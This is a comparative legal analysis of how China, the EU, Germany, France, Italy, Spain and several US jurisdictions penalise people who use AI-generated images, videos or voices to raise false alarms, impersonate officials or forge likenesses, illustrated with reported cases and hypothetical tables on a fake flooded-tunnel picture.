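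Li received an administrative penalty, though the report does not give its length or amount. No one had reported a flood to the police, and they suspected a fake from the start or at least checked before acting. An officer said the post was extremely likely to cause panic but did not say it had caused any. The same facts would probably fall outside South Korea's obstruction offence, because nobody misled an official into doing a duty wrongly.

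Whether a fake involves AI makes little difference to the penalty. During a typhoon that August, Shanghai police penalised 12 people over false posts. One had used AI to generate a video of a woman falling from a building, and another had presented an old video of heavy rain as a new flood. Police put both in administrative detention. A man in Zhejiang who had edited together flood footage from other regions was detained for seven days, as was a man in Guangxi whose false report of a citywide power cut had set off panic buying.

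Public order covers much more than emergencies. In August 2026 police published 14 cases of rumours about businesses, including two in which men had used AI to make videos of car crashes. Another man had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

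Police don't need an impersonation offence to penalise people for fakes that look like official documents. A 37-year-old man in Shenzhen used AI to doctor the city's typhoon safety notices and posted them to attract views. Another man in Guangdong, surnamed Yang, generated false notices closing schools and businesses. Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen posts affected disaster relief, but both men received only administrative penalties. Interference with relief work could have supported a criminal charge under the Supreme People's Court's 2013 list.

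### When a fake becomes a criminal case

On November 24, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of AI-made rumours from that year. Police had imposed administrative penalties in seven and taken "criminal compulsory measures" against the suspect in the other three, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language *Cyber Bureau Publishes Cases of AI-Made Online Rumours* (2026). These measures include criminal detention, formal arrest, bail and confinement at home, none of which is a conviction. No verdict appears to have been publicly reported in any of the three cases.

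One suspect, surnamed Ma, had generated a video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon, a tourist attraction in Hunan, collapsing as people fled. It had a caption saying viewers were safer at home. Another, surnamed Wu, had made a video of a night market in Guangzhou with floodwater almost as high as the power lines. The ministry said both videos had caused public panic. It did not name the charges, but it printed Article 291-1 below the cases, and false reports of a bridge collapse and a flood fit that article well.

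The third suspect, surnamed Han, had posted AI-generated pictures and videos of himself in police uniform with police vehicles behind him. His case is harder to fit into Article 291-1 because the images did not show an emergency. The charge could be picking quarrels or posing as an official. Five months earlier, police in Guangxi had given only an administrative penalty to a man surnamed Huang, who had made AI-generated interviews with fake police officers to promote a business (Global Times, *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors*, 2026). Neither account explains why Han's case was more serious.

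The seven administrative cases don't make the dividing line any clearer. One concerned a false claim that a norovirus outbreak had closed schools in four provinces. Article 291-1 lists epidemics, and the ministry said that this rumour, like the bridge video, had caused panic. The difference may lie in how far each spread or what officials had to do about it, but the ministry published no view counts and described no emergency response. These are police accounts of police decisions, and most of them give no evidence that the false information "disturbed public order".

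Other reports omit even the type of detention police used. The OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities detained four people and penalised 23 others over AI-made flood content that disrupted emergency work. The OECD also reports only that police "detained" the man in Qinghai who faked a photograph of himself in the Yellow River. The search for him would count as an emergency measure under the 2013 list. But if he sent the photograph only to his wife, he hardly spread it "online or in other media", so Article 291-1 would fit poorly. Police could more easily have used the administrative penalty.

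The same difficulty arises with the "homeless intruder" prank, which reached China in October 2025. The OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025) reports that the pictures caused false alarms and police responses. Chinese law, unlike Maryland's, does not mention causing a false report "to be made", so police would have to treat sending the picture to a relative as a deliberate disturbance of public order.

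### The buried child and the duty to label

After an earthquake killed more than 100 people in Tibet on January 7, 2025, a picture of a small child trapped under rubble spread across Chinese social media. The child had six fingers on one hand. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, the picture came from a video that a Douyin channel had posted in November 2024. The channel had disclosed that the child was AI-generated.

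The video became deceptive only when somebody presented the child as an earthquake victim. The OECD's *AI-generated images fuel earthquake misinformation* (2025) mentions legal action against the person responsible but gives neither the charge nor the penalty, so it is not evidence of a criminal conviction. Police also acted against people who had posted news of the earthquake rather than fakes, and Phayul's *21 Tibetan netizens interrogated and punished for sharing updates on Dingri earthquake* describes their penalties.

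China already had labelling rules at the time. The "deep synthesis" provisions, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer AI generators to clearly label realistic content that could confuse the public, and they bar users from removing those labels. According to a Reuters report carried by Zawya, neither companies nor users may use the technology to produce or release untrue information.

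Stricter labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. AI companies must add a hidden label to the file's metadata as well as the visible one. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark any post that has one as AI-generated. If they find no hidden label but detect other signs of AI, they mark the post as suspected AI content. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. They can ask an AI company for a copy without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the company must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

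The measures set no fine or detention for individuals who break them, and leave punishment to regulators and police acting under other laws. Someone who posts an unlabelled AI picture of a sunset has breached the duty, but the platform will most likely just add a label or take the post down. If the picture shows a fake flood, Article 29 applies regardless of the labelling duty, and the missing label is useful mainly as evidence of intent. Someone who cropped off the label would struggle to claim that the picture was a joke everyone would recognise. The company's record could also help police find the maker.

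A clear "AI-generated" label makes it much harder to show that a person deliberately spread a rumour, but labelling does not guarantee safety from prosecution. A post with a small label could still mislead people if its caption presents a fake flood as real.

### The flooded tunnel in China

A car trapped in a flooded tunnel is a "danger", so the invented picture falls within both Article 29 and Article 291-1.

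| What the maker does | Police penalty, Article 29 | Criminal conviction, Article 291-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to an emergency line | Likely, as a false report of a danger | Doubtful, because the maker did not spread it to the public |
| Posts it as a joke in a group chat, and it reaches city hall | Possible, but intent is in dispute | Possible if crews respond and the maker accepted that risk |
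| Posts it publicly, and no official acts | Likely if police notice it | Unlikely without real disorder |
| Posts it with a clear AI label | Unlikely | Almost certainly not guilty |
| Posts a fake video of the mayor ordering an evacuation | Likely | Likely if people leave their homes or crews respond |

A false emergency call backed by a fake picture is the most direct lie to an authority, and in most of the other countries it is the easiest form of deception to prosecute. In China, the caller may face only a few days' detention, but posting the same picture on Douyin could lead to prison if it caused enough disorder.

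A real case resembles the group-chat version. In February 2023, a Hangzhou resident used ChatGPT in a neighbourhood chat to write a mock announcement that the city was lifting its traffic restrictions. Others took it for a real government notice and passed it on. Sixth Tone reports widespread confusion and a police investigation. The resident could argue that a joke among neighbours is not a deliberate rumour. But under Chinese criminal law, people also act intentionally if they know that their conduct will cause harm and let it happen. Someone who made the tunnel picture, watched neighbours forward it and did not correct them would therefore have a weaker defence.

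People who forward the picture also risk punishment, although police may treat them more leniently. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* describes an AI rumour case in which police detained the three people who started the story and gave warnings to six who spread it further.

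## European Union: labelling duties and national false-alarm offences

The European Union has no crime of deceiving the authorities with synthetic media. The AI Act's labelling duty carries only administrative fines, so prosecutors must charge someone over a fake flood under their own country's criminal code. The codes of Germany, France, Italy and Spain all contain false-alarm offences, none of which requires impersonation, but they differ on whether anyone must have responded to the alarm.

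### Why criminal law is mostly national

Under Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU can set minimum rules on serious cross-border crimes in a short list of areas, such as terrorism, human trafficking and computer crime. It does this through directives, which each member state must turn into national law. Governments can add an area to the list only if they all agree and the European Parliament consents.

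The list of crimes for which the EU can require criminal penalties does not include lying to the police. It does include computer crime, but the EU's directive in that area covers attacks on computer systems rather than false content. The EU can also require criminal penalties where they are essential to enforcing a policy on which it has already harmonised the law. In 2024 it used its criminal-law powers against sexual deepfakes of real people, but it chose fines for breaches of the AI Act's labelling rules.

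### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems, such as the company behind an image generator, to mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect. Deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, must tell the audience when an image, video or recording is a deepfake.

The hidden mark does not satisfy the second duty. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools by the time they first encounter the content. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

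The Act's definition of a deepfake refers to "existing" people, places and events. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the definition covers a realistic picture of a car in a tunnel flood that never happened, but not a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The test is objective, so a picture that would falsely appear authentic can be a deepfake even if its maker never meant to fool anyone.

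Deployers must consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and older people who may be easier to mislead. They do not have to consider how third parties might spread the content beyond that audience. So a company that shows an obvious joke to its own staff has probably not breached Article 50 if an employee leaks it and a stranger believes it.

Art and satire get a lighter duty rather than an exemption. The European Commission's *Article 50* lets the deployer disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work if it is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". Because of the word "evidently", the Commission excludes content whose nature is unclear to the audience. It also treats a deepfake that is both informative and creative as informative. A picture of a minister rowing across a flooded parliament would probably qualify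 as satire, but a deadpan picture of a flooded road tunnel, posted as a joke during a storm, probably would not. No disclosure is necessary where the law authorises the use of AI to detect or prosecute crime.

Deployers must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum for such a review. A website that knowingly published a chatbot's story about an invented train crash could hardly rely on that exception.

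### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not change the duty to disclose deepfakes. Under Article 50, it gave extra time only to providers of generative systems already on the market, which had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output. Deepfakes made before August 2 do not need a label.

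The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever is lower, which greatly reduces the maximum for the people most likely to post fake disasters for money. EU law generally counts a self-employed person as a business, so a video creator with a turnover of €20,000 a year would probably face a maximum of €600.

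National market surveillance authorities, which also check whether products comply with EU rules, do most of the enforcement. Anyone can complain to them. Neither the duty nor the fine depends on whether the deepfake caused a search, a panic or any other harm.

### Private pranksters fall outside the Act

Personal, non-professional users of AI are not deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers for the public, gives the example of someone who generates deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, and places this outside the Act. The Commission has thus rejected a reading that could have been argued, that posting a fake to thousands of strangers is no longer "personal".

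Someone counts as a professional if they regularly earn from the activity or act in a business, trade or freelance capacity. Had the EU's rules applied in South Korea, the man in Daejeon who allegedly put an escaped wolf into a street photograph "for fun" would have had no duty to label it, but the YouTuber who earned about 10 million won from false videos would have had to label his. The European Commission interprets the rules as covering deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see their output, including when they post it on the open internet.

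Some cases will be hard to classify, such as a teenager who posts fake disasters to gain followers and hopes to earn money from them later. The teenager has no regular income from this yet, but the exclusion covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional. An authority could argue that building an audience for a future business is already professional, and the examples in the guidelines do not settle the point.

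People who only pass on a fake are not deployers either. If a European city had shared the wolf picture as Daejeon's government did, the city would not have breached Article 50, because it had no control over the use of AI to make the picture. The same goes for social media platforms that only host such pictures. However, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels for deepfakes among the possible measures.

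The provider's duty still applies when the user is exempt. A prankster's picture should therefore carry a hidden mark if the tool complies and nobody has removed it. This duty may be the most useful part of Article 50 for police and rescue services, because they can check for the mark before they send out a crew.

### Six national offences compared

The main offences in the four countries have the following elements.

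| Offence | Who must receive the falsehood | Mental element | Result element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany § 145d, feigning an offence | An authority, or an agency that takes criminal complaints | Knowing it is false | None | 3 years in prison or a fine |
| Germany § 145(1), misuse of emergency calls | Anyone, if the sender feigns an emergency | Intention or certain knowledge | None | 1 year in prison or a fine |
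| France, Article 434-26, false report of an offence | A judicial or administrative authority | Knowing it is false | Needless inquiries | 6 months in prison and a €7,500 fine |
| France, Article 322-14, false information about an attack or disaster | Anyone | Intention; for fake attacks, a purpose of making people believe | None, but a fake disaster must be likely to bring a needless emergency response | 2 years in prison and a €30,000 fine |
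| Italy, Article 658, causing alarm | Not specified, but the alarm must reach an authority or public service | Intention or negligence | Alarm at an authority or public service | 6 months' detention or a €516 fine |
| Spain, Article 561, false alarm | Anyone | Intention | Mobilisation of police, assistance or rescue services | 1 year in prison or a fine |

### Germany: no response needed

Section 145d of Germany's Criminal Code, as translated by the Federal Ministry of Justice, covers anyone who "despite knowing better" misleads an authority into thinking that an unlawful act has been committed. According to teaching notes from Universität Tübingen (2025), no investigation has to follow, and a person can commit the offence by creating suspicious evidence as well as by making a false claim or accusing oneself. This applies readily to synthetic media, because a generated photograph of a burglar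 on a sofa is suspicious evidence even if the person who hands it to the police says very little.

The section is narrower for supposed future crimes, covering only the serious offences listed in section 126, such as murder and arson. Universität Bielefeld's *Grenzen des Vortäuschens einer Straftat* quotes a November 2024 judgment by a local court in Calw insisting on this limit. An AI picture of masked men planning a bank bombing could therefore be a crime, while a picture of boys planning to steal bicycles would not be.

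A flood is not an unlawful act, so fake natural disasters fall under section 145 instead. It punishes people who misuse an emergency number or pretend that others' help is needed because of an accident, a common danger or an emergency. The second part does not mention an authority or a telephone, so it could apply to a picture on social media as well as a staged scene by the roadside. Scheffler (1994), in *Zum Vortäuschen eines Unglücksfalles in verkehrserzieherischer Absicht*, considered whether an automobile club and a broadcaster had broken it by setting up a wrecked car beside a country road to see how passing drivers would react.

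Section 145 has an unusually strict mental element. According to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Ausgewählte Aspekte zur missbräuchlichen Verwendung von Notrufen*, 2025), the accused must either aim to feign an emergency or know for certain that they are doing so. Foreseeing the possibility and accepting it is generally not enough, although it can be enough for obstruction by deception in South Korea. The accused must also realise that what they are signalling would normally bring help. Their motive does not matter, so someone who wants a friend to believe that a driver is drowning acts intentionally even if they mean it as a joke.

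Raising a false alarm by mistake is not a crime in Germany, but the research service notes that police, fire and ambulance services may be able to recover the cost of the call-out from someone who was grossly careless.

Austria has its own version of section 145d, with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. JUSLINE's *§ 298 StGB Vortäuschung einer mit Strafe bedrohten Handlung* exempts people from punishment if they voluntarily ensure that no official investigation results. A prankster who confesses straight after sending the picture may therefore avoid punishment, which is a reason to confess while it can still save the police work.

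### France: a likely response is enough

France also treats false reports of crimes separately from false reports of disasters. Article 434-26 of the Criminal Code, which appears in Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022), covers anyone who falsely reports an offence to an authority and so causes needless inquiries, unless the reported offence is a *contravention*, the lowest category in French law. People who file a complaint online may receive a warning about this article, according to French Business Law's *Article D8-2-6 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*. The article would easily cover the conduct of the woman in Florida who used a ChatGPT portrait to support a false report of sexual battery.

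Article 322-14 does not require the falsehood to reach an authority. Its first paragraph covers false information intended to make people believe that someone has carried out, or will carry out, destruction that endangers people. Its second covers false information that makes people believe in a disaster and is likely to bring out the emergency services needlessly. Like the Texas false-alarm law, the second paragraph depends on the information's likely effect, so a convincing fake picture of a collapsed bridge could be a crime even if no emergency crew responded. A defence lawyer could argue that information "makes people believe" in a disaster only if at least one person believed it.

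Neither article fits a fake about something other than a crime or a disaster. In December 2025 an AI-generated news broadcast about a coup in France spread on Facebook, and President Emmanuel Macron said an African head of state had written to ask what was going on. A coup without destruction is not obviously a disaster, and nobody had reported an offence to the authorities.

An older law, Article 27 of the 1881 press law, fits better. It punishes publishing in bad faith false news, or fabricated or falsified documents, that disturbed the public peace or could have done so (summarised in Ministère de la Justice, 2026). The maximum penalty is a €45,000 fine, with no prison term. Prosecutors normally have only three months from publication to act, and courts must apply the offence consistently with the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. There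 appears to be no public report of a French prosecution over the coup video.

### Italy: negligence, and a penalty for using AI

Of the six offences, Article 658 of Italy's Criminal Code has the lightest maximum penalty and the least demanding mental element. As quoted in Ecoscienza's *La tutela penale del servizio di protezione civile* (2018), it applies to anyone who announces non-existent disasters, accidents or dangers and so causes alarm at an authority or among those who provide a public service. The penalty in the *Codice penale* (2022) is up to six months' detention or a fine of €10 to €516.

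The offence is a *contravvenzione*, the less serious of Italy's two classes of crime, for which either negligence or intention is generally enough for guilt. In principle, a person who believes a fake flood is real and carelessly reports it could be guilty. That person would not be guilty under the main false-report offences in Singapore, England and the American states. Italian prosecutors would still have to show carelessness, and a realistic AI picture makes it easier for the defence to argue that anyone would have been fooled.

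Because the offence is only a *contravvenzione*, Italian law does not punish an attempt, so a hoax that a dispatcher recognises at once may not be a crime under Article 658. The classification also means that a court can let many offenders close the case by paying half the maximum fine, about €258.

If the hoax does more damage, prosecutors can consider Article 340, on interrupting a public service, which carries up to a year in prison. Ecoscienza notes that courts have looked for a minimum level of disruption before applying it. Article 367 applies when someone fakes a crime rather than a danger. It covers false reports and fabricating the traces of an offence, and carries one to three years in prison.

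Italy has also made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance, under a law that took effect on October 10, 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The circumstance applies only if the AI system was an "insidious means" because of its nature or the way the offender used it, or if its use hindered public or private defence or made the consequences of the crime worse. It can apply to almost any offence and normally raises the penalty by up to a third. The same law created a separate offence of spreading harmful deepfakes of a person.

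A one-third increase would raise the maximum sentence for a false alarm under Article 658 only from six months to eight. To obtain the increase, prosecutors would need evidence that AI made the picture and that it met one of the three conditions. A picture would probably qualify if it held up a rescue crew for hours because nobody could tell it was generated. It might not qualify if it had a visible watermark and accompanied a telephone call that would have sent out the crew anyway.

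### Spain: somebody has to turn out

Article 561 of Spain's Criminal Code covers anyone who causes police, assistance or rescue services to mobilise by falsely claiming or simulating a danger to the community or a disaster in which someone needs help. The penalty is three months and a day to one year in prison, or a daily fine for three to eighteen months. The word "simulates" is broad enough to cover a picture without any words.

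Mobilisation is a result element of the offence, so prosecutors must prove that the fake caused the services to mobilise. As in South Korea, it is generally enough that the accused foresaw this result as a real possibility and went ahead, even if disruption was not the goal. Unlike South Korea's obstruction offence, Article 561 can also support a charge of attempt if the services recognise the fake before they leave.

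Article 457 separately punishes false reports of a crime, but only with a fine and only if the report sets off legal proceedings. This leaves a gap for the intruder prank, because a stranger on the sofa is unlikely to count as a danger to the community, and a prankster who texts the picture to a relative has reported nothing to an official.

### European cases

There appears to be no public report of a conviction in any EU country for misleading police or rescuers with AI-made media. The AI-altered police report that circulated in Romania in January 2026 misled the public about a protest, and there seems to be no known verdict over it either.

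An Italian hoax from the Covid-19 epidemic gives some idea of how prosecutors might handle an AI case. A 55-year-old man in Bronte, Sicily, allegedly made a fake teletext page announcing 50 infected pupils at two local schools and the imminent arrival of civil protection teams. He sent it to his WhatsApp contacts, and panic spread through the area, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Bronte, pubblica una falsa schermata del televideo*. The Carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces, reported him for causing alarm under Article 658 and for a separate minor offence, spreading false news capable of disturbing public order. The outcome does not seem to be public.

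Like the man in Daejeon, he started with private messages, but the police still used an offence about alarming the authorities. Article 658 specifies where the alarm must arise, but not who must receive the announcement. He did not need AI, because a teletext page is a few lines of coloured text on a black background. If he had asked a chatbot to design it after October 2025, prosecutors could have asked for a higher penalty, but they would have struggled to show that the chatbot made the page more insidious.

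### The flooded tunnel in Germany and Spain

Germany's section 145 and Spain's Article 561 both cover fake disasters, but they treat a fabricated picture of a car in a flooded tunnel quite differently.

| What the maker does | Germany, § 145(1) | Spain, Article 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to an emergency line | Guilty | Guilty if services mobilise; otherwise at most an attempt |
| Posts it as a joke in a group chat, and it reaches city hall | Guilty only if the maker meant the chat to believe it, or knew that it would | Guilty if services mobilise and the maker foresaw and accepted that |
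| Posts it publicly, and no official acts | Guilty if the maker meant people to believe it | Not guilty of the completed offence |
| Posts it with a clear AI label | Almost certainly not guilty | Almost certainly not guilty |
| Posts a fake video of the mayor ordering an evacuation | Unclear, because an order to leave is not plainly a call for help | Guilty if services mobilise |

In the group chat, a German court would focus on what the maker wanted the other members to believe. If they had been swapping absurd flood pictures all evening, the maker could argue that nobody was supposed to believe this one. Being vaguely aware that somebody might believe it would not normally be enough for a conviction. In Spain, the same awareness could be enough once a fire engine had left the station. But if city hall only posted a warning on its website, a Spanish court would have to decide whether any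 of the services in Article 561 had mobilised.

The AI Act would add little in either country. The person in the chat has no duty to label the picture, and neither does the one who posts it publicly for fun. If the maker of the mayor video runs a profitable channel of fake news clips, a market surveillance authority could fine the maker for the missing label, even if the prosecutor decided the video was not a crime.

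## Offences that depend on a copied face, voice or badge

Under the false-alarm laws, the mayor's face in the fake evacuation video only makes the lie more convincing. Other laws make copying a person or an office part of the crime itself. Some apply to people who pose as officials, and others to people who make or spread a realistic fake of a real person. Synthetic media showing only a wolf, a fire or a flooded tunnel usually falls outside both kinds of law, even if it causes a large emergency response, because it copies neither a person nor an office.

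### Posing as a federal official

The main US federal offence, 18 USC 912, applies to anyone who falsely pretends to be a federal officer or employee. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *8.50 False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee*, the accused must also have "acted as such" or used the role to demand or obtain something of value. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutions are rare, and TRAC, a data project at Syracuse University, counted 21 from October 2025 up to June 2026.

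*United States v. Jeremy Wade* (2020), a case from Wisconsin, shows what acting in the role means. In 2018 Wade wore a badge and a gun to visit a woman he had known at high school. He told her he was a federal drug agent and showed her a mug shot of an invented suspect. About a week later he left a fake agent's business card in her mailbox, with a note asking for information about the suspect and suggesting a date. A jury convicted him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Judge Manion.

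Wade had argued that he wanted romance and did not intend to defraud anyone. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove intent to defraud separately. They had to prove that he knew he was not an agent, and that he did something in the role to make the woman act as she otherwise would not have. The court said the second requirement separates a criminal from a "mere braggart" and keeps the offence compatible with the First Amendment. A man who tells strangers in a bar that he works for the FBI, and wants nothing from them, has probably committed no federal crime.

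By the same reasoning, saying that the impersonation was for fun would not help a prankster. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1470. False Personation*, an archived guide for prosecutors, also takes the view that the statute does not require the victim to have relied on the lie, though it acknowledges an older appeals ruling that treated reliance as essential.

### The fake Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable described in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign* reports that the account's display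 name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which is not Rubio's address.

The cable suggested that the aim was to obtain information or access to accounts. One official said the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Matthew Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

This fits section 912 well. The sender claimed to be a federal officer and, in that role, tried to get other officials to reply. One recipient got a text message inviting them to talk on Signal, much as Wade's card invited the woman to text him. Under the Justice Department's reading, the hoax's failure would not be a defence. But prosecutors lack a defendant. The cable named no suspect, and there appears to be no public report of a charge. Prosecutors might also be unable to reach an impostor working abroad.

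Section 912 fits less well when someone openly posts a fake video of an official on their own account. A person who posts a fake clip of Rubio closing an embassy, for example, has portrayed Rubio but has not clearly pretended to *be* him. Courts could treat the clip as a kind of costume, but that would stretch a statute about people who assume a role.

### Two bills on AI and federal officials

The Rubio messages, and similar ones imitating White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, prompted two bills in the US House of Representatives. One is the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced on November 25, 2025. Most of it would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. It would also add the words "including with the use of artificial intelligence" to section 912 and set a fine of up to $1 million for offenders who use AI.

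Posing as a federal official by any means is already a crime under section 912, and the bill would keep the three-year maximum sentence. Its changes would therefore matter less than the headline of NBC News' *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025) suggests. The clearest change is to the fine, which is generally limited to $250,000 for an individual convicted of a federal felony. According to Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud*, civil liberties groups have asked how prosecutors would prove the use of AI.

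U.S. Congress' *AI Impersonation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that six Democrats introduced that July, would go further. It would apply to anyone who knowingly uses AI to impersonate a federal officer, including by mimicking a voice or likeness without an explicit disclaimer, and so produces materially false or misleading content. It does not require the person to act in the role, so it would probably cover someone who posts the embassy clip, although its definition of impersonation still refers to representing "oneself" as somebody else. Both bills protect satire only if it clearly discloses that it is fake.

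Neither bill is law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 6306 (119th) Legislative Design*, a tracking page, listed the AI Fraud Deterrence Act as still before the House Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and no vote appears to have been publicly reported since. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Another federal proposal, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, targets impersonation scams, according to *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear*, from Rep. Buchanan's office. A Senate committee has also approved a bill that would make platforms remove unlicensed deepfakes of people, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

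### A forged police card in Jeju

The best-documented conviction involving an AI-made badge comes from South Korea, where the main charge was robbery. At about 1:50 a.m. on May 27, 2026, a man in his thirties showed a woman in Jeju City a police identity card he had forged with AI and told her he had come to carry out a search. Once inside, he made her go into the bathroom and took cash and jewellery worth about 3 million won (roughly US$2,000). Police arrested him the next day.

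*Man Who Forged a Police ID with AI and Robbed a Woman's Home* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Jeju District Court sentenced the man in September to two years in prison, suspended for four years, and 80 hours of community service. He had admitted everything. The court held that he had planned the crime, exploited his victims' vulnerability and damaged public trust in the police. It also gave him credit for his remorse and for settling with both the woman and another person, from whom he had earlier stolen about 1 million won. Robbery normally carries at least three years in prison in South Korea, so his remorse and the settlements must have reduced his sentence considerably.

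The court treated the forged card mainly as a method of committing the robbery, which would still have been a robbery with a toy badge. South Korea has an offence of posing as a public official, but like section 912 it also requires the impostor to exercise the official's authority. Pretending to search a flat would be strong evidence of that. Someone who only claims an official title faces a small fine under the Minor Offences Act.

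Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) contains a similar rule for fake police officers. The accused must have claimed or appeared to be an officer and done something intended to suggest they were on duty. A reasonable person must also have been likely to believe it. A crude AI-made card might therefore fail the American test even if it fooled one frightened person.

### Forged likenesses in three American states

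In 2025 New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington each created a crime of faking a person's likeness, and none is limited to sexual images or elections. These laws avoid the difficulty with the embassy clip because the accused does not have to pretend to be anyone. Making or distributing the fake can be enough if the accused had the required purpose.

| Law | Whose likeness | Mental element | Main exceptions | Maximum prison term |
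|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | A person who did not do or say what the fake shows | Purpose of committing or furthering another crime, or knowing that someone else will use the fake that way | Content that a reasonable viewer would recognise as satire, comment, news or research, or as fake | 5 years |
| Pennsylvania | An actual, identifiable individual | Intent to defraud or injure, or to help someone else do so | Constitutionally protected activity; reasonable steps to warn viewers | 5 years, or 7 in a scheme to defraud |
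| Washington | An actual, identifiable individual | Intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose | Art, satire, commentary and matters of public interest | Just under 1 year |

None of these offences requires that anyone believed the fake or suffered harm. The most demanding requirement is the accused's purpose. In Pennsylvania and Washington, the accused must also have known, or had good reason to know, that the likeness was fake. This is a lower standard than in the false-report laws, which require actual knowledge.

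The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40* has the closest connection to deceiving the authorities, because its list of further crimes includes false public alarms. It also lists the chapter of the state code that covers false reports to the police and posing as a public servant. Somebody who fakes a video of a fire chief to empty a stadium could therefore commit two crimes, and the judge would have to impose consecutive sentences. A person who recklessly passes on a fake that somebody else made for a criminal purpose commits a lesser offence.

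Under this law, the use of AI works much like an aggravating factor. Using a copied likeness in a prank is legal if the prank itself is legal. But the penalty could be harsh, because the deepfake crime carries up to five years in prison even when the underlying offence is petty.

Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) requires an intention to "defraud or injure anyone" and has no list of crimes. That requirement fits a scammer who clones a voice to beg a grandmother for bail money, but a hoaxer who only wants to waste police time could reasonably argue that he intends neither. The basic offence is a misdemeanour with a fine of $1,500 to $10,000, according to Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability*. It covers people who both create and distribute the likeness, so it seems to exclude someone who only shares another person's fake.

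Washington's law covers distributors even if they didn't make the fake. The phrase "any other unlawful purpose" makes the law broad, and would presumably cover raising a false alarm. But the likeness must be "indistinguishable" from a genuine recording, so a visible flaw could defeat the charge.

BakerHostetler's *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes* (2025) calls Washington's law the first in the United States to cover all malicious deepfakes. New Jersey's governor had signed a similarly broad law two weeks earlier, though that law depends more heavily on a second crime.

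Because these laws require a real person, they don't cover most of the fakes that have misled police and rescuers. The images of the escaped wolf, the crocodile and the collapsed bridge depict nobody, and neither does the image of the AI-generated intruder if the man shown doesn't exist. If the woman in Florida had used a real neighbour's face to support her false report of an attack, she might have committed a forged-likeness offence under laws like these, and the neighbour might have been held overnight. New Jersey's wording, "a person", is slightly looser than "an actual and identifiable individual", but the legislature's findings refer to the privacy and reputation of the people depicted, which an invented person doesn't have.

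### Forged endorsements in New York

Prosecutors in Queens have used forgery, a much older offence, against fakes of people and institutions. On June 24, 2026, police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi, who had run unsuccessfully for New York City Council the year before. According to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026), he is charged with third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments and could face up to two years in prison.

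Rinaldi allegedly posted an endorsement sheet with the genuine logo of the Queens Jewish Alliance, which had not endorsed him. He also allegedly invented a *New York Post* story in which a Democratic council member backed him, with a doctored photograph of the two shaking hands. The charges quote the prompt he allegedly typed, "face swap the man on the left". Other posts were AI-generated videos that appeared to show endorsements from a police precinct and an elementary school. Rinaldi would neither confirm nor deny making the posts and called the case an attack on free speech. There appears to be no public report of a verdict.

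Forgery in New York means falsely making, completing or altering a "written instrument" with intent to defraud, deceive or injure. The definition includes online writing. The endorsement sheet fits it most easily because it seemed to come from an organisation that never issued it. The newspaper story is similar. The photograph and the videos are harder to fit because a face contains no writing, although captions and logos might.

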